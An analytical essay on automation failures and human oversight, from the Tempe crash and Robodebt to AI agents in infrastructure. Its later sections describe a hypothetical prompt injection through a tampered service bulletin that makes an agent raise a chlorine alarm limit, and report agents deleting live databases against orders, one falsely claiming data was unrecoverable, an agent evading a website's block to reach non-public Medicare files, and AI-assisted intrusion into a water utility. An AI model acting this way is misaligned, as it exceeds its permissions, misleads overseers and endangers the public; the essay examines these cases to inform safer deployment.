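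The software calculated that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid stopping hard for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to take over in the meantime. But the driver got no warning until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Someone who first had to look up and make sense of the road did not have enough time.

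The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's supervision. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. Bainbridge's work gives reason to expect that a lone person with almost nothing to do will stop watching.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or overlook what it fails to report, despite contrary evidence. The two overlap, and both make people slower to notice a fault.

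Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has not prompted them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong prompt. FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission when they took silent alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a well-known example of an error of commission, from a 1992 flight simulation by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist prompted pilots dealing with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted it, 75% of the pilots did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

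Experience may not prevent errors when automation fails. In a later study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms, wrong advice from a computer made them less accurate at every level of experience.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at evidence that contradicts the machine from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. During the 2003 Iraq War, crews operating the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. They followed the system's classification of the targets even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a prompt to check the evidence might help an operator who has not looked at it, but the Patriot crews already had reason to doubt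 the system.

People can also trust automation too little. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people reject a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the program is more accurate than they are. On Air France 447, the pilot may have disbelieved a correct stall warning while following a misleading display. Advice to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped him decide which of the two to doubt.

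### What happens to awareness when a machine does the work

Accidents cannot show how people would have performed with less automation, so researchers have tested this in simulations. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with one of five levels of help from a computer adviser, from none to full automation. The adviser then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

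In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the automation failed, and awareness was lowest under full automation. They had still taken in the basic facts, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that participants had changed from working through the information to passively receiving it. A clear screen may therefore not be enough if the operator has had no reason to think about what is on it.

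*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

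This boundary is useful for deciding how to connect AI to a plant. A program that displays "chlorine is falling faster than usual" leaves the choice of response to the operator, while one that proposes a new dose has already chosen one. The boundary is not exact, because awareness improved in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment when the machine chose between options. The meta-analysis compared levels of automation in simulated tasks, so an owner cannot use its results to estimate how often a trained operator will fail to take over a real plant.

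### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's claim about lost skill. They asked 16 airline pilots to handle routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using different amounts of conventional automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised.

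The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The results suggest that Bainbridge was right about knowledge but perhaps too pessimistic about physical skill. The sample was small, and the researchers had no record of how well the pilots flew before they began to rely on automation.

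The best-known evidence on skill loss from AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the video screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors were all experienced.

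Before the AI system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Skill loss is one possible cause, but the study was observational and cannot rule out others. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The doctors were also busier, as total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Detection with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved unaided before. If only their skill had changed, the AI should have made up for more of the loss. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have used thousands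 of times. They may instead have become less attentive, which could be easier to reverse. A longer study of the same doctors, with a comparison group that never used AI, would help to separate these explanations.

### Does supervising AI agents make people worse at it?

Colonoscopists still do the examination themselves, whereas someone supervising an AI agent may only approve or reject its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this role weakens the abilities it requires.

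Mitchell and colleagues base part of their argument on research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also cite users who grew tired of approval requests and stopped reading them closely. These findings show that supervision can be poor and that people struggle to keep up with the amount of material an agent produces.

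This evidence does not show that supervisors get steadily worse. Mitchell and colleagues support that claim with studies of skill loss among people who used AI to help with a task, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Those writers were not supervising a system that could act by itself, and a change in brain activity during one task does not measure lasting ability. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Researchers could test its central claim by planting errors in an agent's work and comparing how many the same supervisors caught before and after several months in the job.

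Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve work too readily, developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality when they train the next version, and agents become better at getting approval than at being right. The word "potential" is fair because, although the weaknesses in training are known, nobody has yet measured the decline in supervision over time.

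People may adapt to supervising agents, as they did to search engines, but there is good reason to expect this to be harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. For now, an owner has better grounds for expecting supervisors to become careless about approvals than for expecting them to lose their skills permanently.

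### Whether training and better displays are enough

Many engineers would blame these problems on badly prepared people and bad screens, and the 2003 blackout strongly supports this view. A warning that the alarms had failed, a wall map and some practice handling emergencies might have saved FirstEnergy most of the 37 minutes it lost. Bainbridge also recommended practice, with operators either running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or training on a simulator.

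Training is less reliable for faults that nobody has rehearsed. The Air France crew had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but the exercise did not include the many messages that appeared on the screen in the accident. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why the crew did not connect what they saw with the procedure they had learned. A simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers have thought of, so training for other faults has to teach general ways of solving problems.

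Written procedures have a similar limit. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training and design also work only because people adapt what they do to the situation. Engineers often treat that variability as a fault to remove, which may remove what makes a person useful in an emergency.

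Better displays can shorten diagnosis, but a display that is ideal for normal operation may hide the start of a problem. Bainbridge also wondered whether operators would remember less about a plant if its displays were so clear that they never had to think. Mitchell and colleagues accept that people supervising agents need better tools, but note that someone attentive still has to read an agent's explanations, and that those explanations can be wrong.

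Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice from real faults, so they need the most training. Their employer may find the expense hard to justify because, judging by the system's record, the operators will hardly ever use that training.

Training helps operators respond faster, but some failures develop too quickly for even a well-trained person to respond in time. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a process manually if they could safely leave it alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

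Volvo had fitted the car in Tempe with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation turned it off whenever the test software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

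## What happens when institutions let automated decisions stand unchecked

A wrong decision about someone's benefits is harder to notice than a blackout, because it looks the same as a right one until a person with the authority to reverse it checks. The fourth premise is that such errors persist in institutions that have given up review. Three public-service scandals test this premise: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and the British Post Office's Horizon accounts. All three relied on conventional software, not modern AI.

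### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The government later set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), before the scheme the department compared the income recipients declared with what their employers had told the tax office. It then picked out the roughly 20,000 files a year most likely to show a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and amounts.

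Under Robodebt, software sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, earning nothing. They declare all this correctly. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the software treats them as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefits.

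The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. If a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, a person with no income is entitled to the full A$550. The software uses their average income of A$1,000, which would entitle them to only A$125, so it finds an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to about A$6,080, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates their income while they were working, but they received no benefit in those months, so this doesn't reduce the false debt.

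Averaging is accurate for people who earn a steady wage all year, but they seldom need benefits. A researcher who studied averaging for the inquiry pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were also at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### Five years of warnings

The department planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and the government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

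In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based each payment on what a person actually earned that fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. Trials that year showed that only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be calculated by averaging alone.

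By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about people facing debts they did not owe, including an account of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. In April he concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

Meanwhile, tribunal members were cancelling individual debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, although an appeal might have led to a binding ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but nobody asked the firm to finalise the advice. When a recipient named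 Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

A second court case and advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, ended the practice in November 2019. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion, according to Tasmanian Times. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but the department had no lawful proof of how much. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

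The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

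### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and went into use in October 2013. It decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. A state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

By August 2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from that review and does not cover all the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was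 reviewing about 28,000 more and had so far reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year. If that rate held for the rest, about two-thirds of the findings in the two groups combined were wrong.

Part of the cause was a data-import fault that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. Many could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly.

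The appeals people did bring should have exposed the problem sooner. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so an agency should expect its loss rate on appeal to exceed its overall error rate. Even so, an agency that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to review a random sample of its other cases. Michigan added a staff check only in 2015, after claimants' advocates and local reporters had publicised the false accusations and as the state's auditor was preparing a critical report.

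### The Post Office's accounts

Subpostmasters, who run most Post Office branches as independent businesses, recorded their transactions in Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu. When bugs made money appear to be missing, the Post Office demanded that they repay it and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. British courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The official inquiry considers it a real possibility that the scandal contributed to 13 suicides.

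The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" until it replaced that version in 2010. The replacement also had bugs. The inquiry's first volume covers the effects on victims and their compensation, and leaves the question of who was to blame to a later volume.

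With Horizon, unlike the other two systems, investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries made every decision about guilt, yet the errors still lasted for 16 years. Putting a person in charge of every decision does not help if that person accepts the computer's figures as fact.

Subpostmasters exposed the scandal themselves by comparing their experiences, and 555 of them sued. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that cleared hundreds more people. By 30 September 2026, claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

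### Burden of proof and appeal

In each case, people had to disprove a result that they had little means of checking.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was automated | Averaging income and raising debts | Deciding who had committed fraud | Keeping branch accounts |
| Who had to prove the error | Recipients, using old payslips | Claimants, by appealing | Subpostmasters, without access to Fujitsu's fault records |
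| How long it lasted | About four years | Nearly two years | At least 16 years |
| What exposed it | Press reports, tribunal decisions and two court cases | Advocates, reporters and a state audit | Subpostmasters' campaign and a group lawsuit |

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, even though the prosecution is supposed to bear the burden of proof in a criminal case. A subpostmaster who could see only a shortfall on a screen had trouble producing that evidence. In Australia, welfare recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online.

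The burden of proof matters most when people do not respond. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 letters about debts that do not exist. If 40% of people reply, as in the Robodebt trials, and half of those can find their payslips, the agency will cancel 2,000 debts and collect on the other 8,000. If the agency had to prove each debt before collecting, a failure to reply would cost the agency money instead of the recipient.

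Robodebt resembled a plant control program that acts unless an operator objects, but it relied on benefit recipients to catch its errors, and a recipient might have moved house and never received the letter. A plant engineer would not count an operator who might be absent as a safeguard.

Appeals are also a weak way to find faults, because each one corrects a single case. They protect everyone else only if somebody collects the results, looks for a pattern and has the power to stop the program. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the underlying rules so that outside experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, which would not have to wait for a complaint.

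The institutions had a financial reason not to look for errors. Robodebt's errors counted towards its promised savings, and subpostmasters repaid losses that had never happened. In Michigan, a fund consisting mostly of fines from fraud claims grew from $3.1 million to $155 million after 2011, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, although that period began two years before MiDAS was introduced. A water company that adds too much of a chemical to its supply will hear from its customers and pay for the repair, but it may be slower to notice a billing program that overcharges them.

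### Who takes the blame

The subpostmasters were caught in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failing system takes the blame, despite having had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

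One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, where the public focused on the pilots' mistakes much more than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared to take over. The Tempe crash fits the same pattern. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Elish argues that in such cases too much of it falls on one person instead of on those who designed the job.

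The subpostmasters are a stronger example because most had done nothing wrong. They used Horizon every day but could not inspect or repair it. Robodebt fits less well because benefit recipients did not operate the system.

A responsibility gap is a different problem, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described it in 2004 in machines that learn. If a machine's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, its makers may be unable to predict it and its operators may be unable to control it. Neither group would then meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility. Critics reply that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking that risk.

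In all three scandals, people wrote the rules and other people knew or could have found out that the results were wrong, so none involved a gap of this kind. It has still been difficult to hold those people to account because many of them each did a small part, the records are vast, and the evidence is hard to use in court. British police investigating the Post Office scandal had eight million documents and had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aim to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, more than 28 years after the first convictions.

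A learned system could make it harder to hold someone responsible because, beyond the practical difficulties, there may be nobody who is responsible. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues gives a small hint of how this could happen. Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, but they did not hold the software's developer any more responsible than the other participants did. An owner who wants somebody to answer for a system should therefore name that person, and give them the power to stop it, before the system goes into use.

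### What automation added to bad policy

The officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme were responsible for breaking the law, and they could have done the same without software. They chose averaging, ignored their own lawyers and misled the Ombudsman. In a 2015 version of the scheme, staff handled the cases by hand, and the department still raised debts from the tax office's figures when people did not reply. The later scheme also employed many people, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire temporary staff to answer enquiries. These staff could help people use the system but could not change the policy.

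This is a good objection. It rules out the idea that automation alone caused these scandals, and it suggests that better software would not have been enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that reforms since the inquiry protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

But automation made the bad policy much more damaging, mainly by allowing far more reviews. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, checking 866,857 possible overpayments would have taken more than 43 years. The old process had also started with the files most likely to contain a large overpayment. Automation extended the reviews to the rest, so a larger share of the people accused probably owed little or nothing, just as a larger share of an alarm's warnings are false when the fault it detects is rarer.

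Automation also removed a check on errors. Compliance officers phoned employers to establish the facts, and a call would also have revealed that a recipient had worked for only half the year. When the department automated the job, it continued to issue debts without the calls that caught such mistakes. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the inquiry called the removal of human intervention "a key factor". An organisation that automates a task needs to find out what else the people doing it were noticing.

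Finally, the computer's results carried more weight than they deserved. This effect is the hardest to measure, because institutions also defend mistakes made by people. Horizon is the best evidence for it. A branch manager's handwritten claim that £10,000 was missing would have led to questions about the manager's arithmetic, but when Horizon showed a shortfall, investigators looked for a thief. Automation bias probably played a part, and so did the Post Office's interest in defending a system all its branches depended on.

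Automation can make errors easier to correct once someone decides to look. Because Robodebt treated everyone the same way, a single legal conclusion applied to every averaged debt, and the department could search its records for the people affected. If thousands of clerks had each made different mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file. The fourth premise therefore depends less on whether a person makes each decision than on whether someone independent regularly examines the results and can stop the program.

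We cannot tell from these scandals, or from other famous failures, how often errors persist. Amsterdam is a partial contrast, and this time the software was AI. The city built a machine learning model called Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that early tests had shown the model wrongly flagging migrants more often than other applicants, so its developers adjusted it. In a trial on real applications, it then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. Officials had measured the errors before expanding the system and were willing to lose the money they had spent on it. A flag also led only to an investigation, so a caseworker could clear a wrongly flagged applicant before the applicant lost any money.

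## Whether the lessons of older automation apply to AI agents

Most of the failures described so far involved conventional software, which follows written rules. An AI agent works out its own steps from a request in ordinary language, so a utility thinking of buying one could reasonably ask what it can learn from the 737 MAX or Robodebt.

The evidence about people applies best to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, and operators who have watched an agent work well for a year will probably trust it in the same way. Someone who only approves an agent's work may also lose working knowledge of the plant, much as Bainbridge described. The evidence about institutions applies too. Someone an agent wrongly accuses of fraud will need a working appeals process as much as a Michigan claimant did.

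Evidence about how older software fails is a weaker guide to how AI agents will fail. MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading in the same way on every flight, so engineers could reproduce the fault, correct it and test the correction. An agent might cope with a false reading that no engineer planned for, but it might fail at a task it completed correctly the day before.

### What agents could do better

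Several earlier failures happened because nobody read or connected available information, such as the unread e-mails at Knight Capital and the phone calls to FirstEnergy's control room. A language model can process free text that an ordinary alarm system cannot, so an agent with access to the e-mails and notes of the calls might have flagged both problems. It could also search years of maintenance logs for a fault similar to the current one, even if technicians had described it in different words.

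Agents can also use information that nobody planned for. After a wildfire, an agent could read the fire service's warning, look up how ash affects chlorine and suggest extra samples. Its advice might be wrong, but a chlorine controller cannot use the warning at all.

An agent can also state its plan before it acts, so an operator can question the plan and spot a false assumption. An operator cannot do this with a learned controller that outputs only a dose. An agent's explanation is less useful as evidence of why it acted, because the model generates the explanation like any other text and may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the action.

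Nobody has shown that an agent would have caught the faults at Knight or FirstEnergy in time, and if it had raised too many false warnings, they would have gone unread, as Knight's e-mails did. But an agent needs only read access to provide nearly all of these benefits. It can search a utility's logs, check its alarms and draft a plan without being able to change any settings.

### Why one request can lead to different actions

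An agent may respond differently to the same request at different times. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the other text in its input, and changes in the agent's surroundings. A developer can reduce the randomness, but the other two causes remain.

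An agent that doesn't always respond the same way to the same request is harder to test. Suppose a certain request leads an agent to take a harmful step 2% of the time. An engineer who tries the request 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If staff make the request 50 times a day, the agent will take the harmful step about once a day. By the rule of three, the engineer would need about 150 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, and those trials would cover only one wording of one request.

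Conventional software can be unpredictable too. The AWS outage of October 2025 resulted from unlucky timing, but engineers could trace the fault to a particular check and correct it. When an AI agent fails, they may have no single line of code to correct, and a change that prevents one bad response may alter other responses.

### How a document can change a setting

Suppose a water plant uses an agent to help with maintenance. The agent reads manufacturers' documents, compares them with the plant's records and drafts work orders. The installer gave it an existing account that can also change alarm settings, because that was quicker than setting up a new one. The agent has excess privilege, meaning more access than its task needs.

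One day the agent opens a service bulletin for a dosing pump. Someone has tampered with the bulletin and added an instruction to raise the limit for the high-chlorine alarm. The agent raises the limit. The change doesn't affect the water that day, but if the dose later climbs too high, the alarm will sound late or not at all. The plant's log records a routine change by an authorised account.

This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads while working affects it as an instruction from the user would. It can happen because the model receives the operator's request and the bulletin as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the operator's words priority, but the model still has to infer which passages are instructions and which are only information. A conventional program that copies a pump's serial number from a form doesn't have this problem, because it can't carry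 out anything else written on the form.

The bulletin could do this much damage only because the agent had both weaknesses. Without write access, the agent could still have recommended the wrong limit, but an operator could have rejected it. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone without authority uses the agent's authority. The tampered document can also reach people through other routes. Thapa and colleagues point out that other tools and automated workflows may reuse an assistant's wrong information, which delays containment and makes recovery harder.

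The same thing could happen without an attacker. A genuine bulletin might cover two pump models and recommend changing a limit on only one of them, and the agent might change it on the other. Filters that look for hostile instructions would probably miss this, because the bulletin contains none. Even against attackers, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect controls on what an agent reads to give only partial protection. Asking an operator to approve each change would help as long as the operator kept reading the requests. Restricting the agent's permissions is more dependable, because it works whatever the document contains.

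### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database even though its user had ordered it to change nothing. The user, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, was testing an agent from Replit, which lets people build programs by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems.

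The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. In an emergency, such a false report could do more harm than the deletion, because an operator who believed it might abandon a repair that would have worked. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an explanation in which it had "panicked". A person might describe a mistake that way, but the description doesn't establish what went wrong inside the model.

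Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases addresses the main weakness, which was that the freeze had not cut off the agent's access to the live data.

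Newer agents can fail in the same way. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, a May 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a similar loss that a technology company's founder had recently disclosed. The agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem it ran into during another task, even though its standing instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands.

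The cause of a disruption at AWS in December 2025 is in dispute. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that the tool had chosen to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. The newspaper said the outage lasted 13 hours. The Decoder reported that it affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. It was much smaller than the AWS outage two months earlier, which had no reported AI involvement.

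Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It received no customer enquiries about the interruption. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times about two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", in which engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. It had earlier said that the second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as affecting AWS.

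The two explanations of the December disruption can both be true. An engineer's broader-than-expected permissions could explain how the tool was able to delete a working environment, but not why it would do so when asked to fix it. A person with the same access might have made a smaller repair. Amazon responded by requiring a second review before anyone gets access to live systems, which suggests that it considered the old arrangement too loose.

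None of these agents was running physical equipment, and the cases do not show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Engineers also delete databases by accident, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools. The deletions do show that a written instruction to an agent is a poor substitute for limiting its access. Replit could restore Lemkin's records from a copy, but a water company cannot take back badly dosed water after sending it to customers.

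### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site gives researchers statistics on health spending and is separate from the system that handles patients' claims. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models looked up facts about Australia. When the site blocked some of the agent's requests for information, the agent found a way around the block.

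The agent reached files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI says the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Officials also checked three other government sites and found that contact with them appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A forensic investigation is still under way.

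OpenAI says it learned of the access in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity, so the agent's actions had gone unnoticed for at least six weeks. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, informed the national cyber security centre five days later, and Albanese told the public in late September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that e-mails and texts show delays within the government as well.

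OpenAI had given the agent a bounded task, but the agent went beyond it, and the company's monitoring did not reveal this until much later. Six weeks without detection did little harm to a website full of statistics, but the same delay at a water plant, where operators might have only a few hours to intervene, would have made any response useless.

The case also shows that an infrastructure owner cannot fully protect itself by being careful with its own AI. Services Australia had not deployed this agent and could not switch it off. Its site was old, and the government now plans to move the data to a better-protected platform. Older systems sometimes rely on visitors giving up after an error message, which is reasonable for most people but not for a program that keeps trying other routes to its goal.

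In other incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into several companies' systems. A Siemens Energy security executive, writing in POWER, calls these incidents near-misses for critical infrastructure.

### When attackers use AI

Attackers who use AI are a separate problem, because they can target a utility that has no AI of its own. Keeping agents out of the plant would not protect it from them.

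Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and build tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, but once inside the utility's business network, it identified a server connecting that network to the operational technology and singled out the server as a valuable target.

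Claude then tried to get into the server by guessing passwords. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's equipment. The techniques were already well known. AI mainly saved time, producing in hours tools that would normally have taken days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker did not seem to have.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, as saying that generative AI lowers the barrier to such attacks "almost to zero". This case supports a weaker claim, because AI brought an attacker with no evident interest in water systems only as far as the login page of one, where an ordinary password kept the attacker out. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, has not seen AI disrupt industrial plants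 by itself in real attacks. The company would benefit if the danger seemed greater, which makes its restraint more credible.

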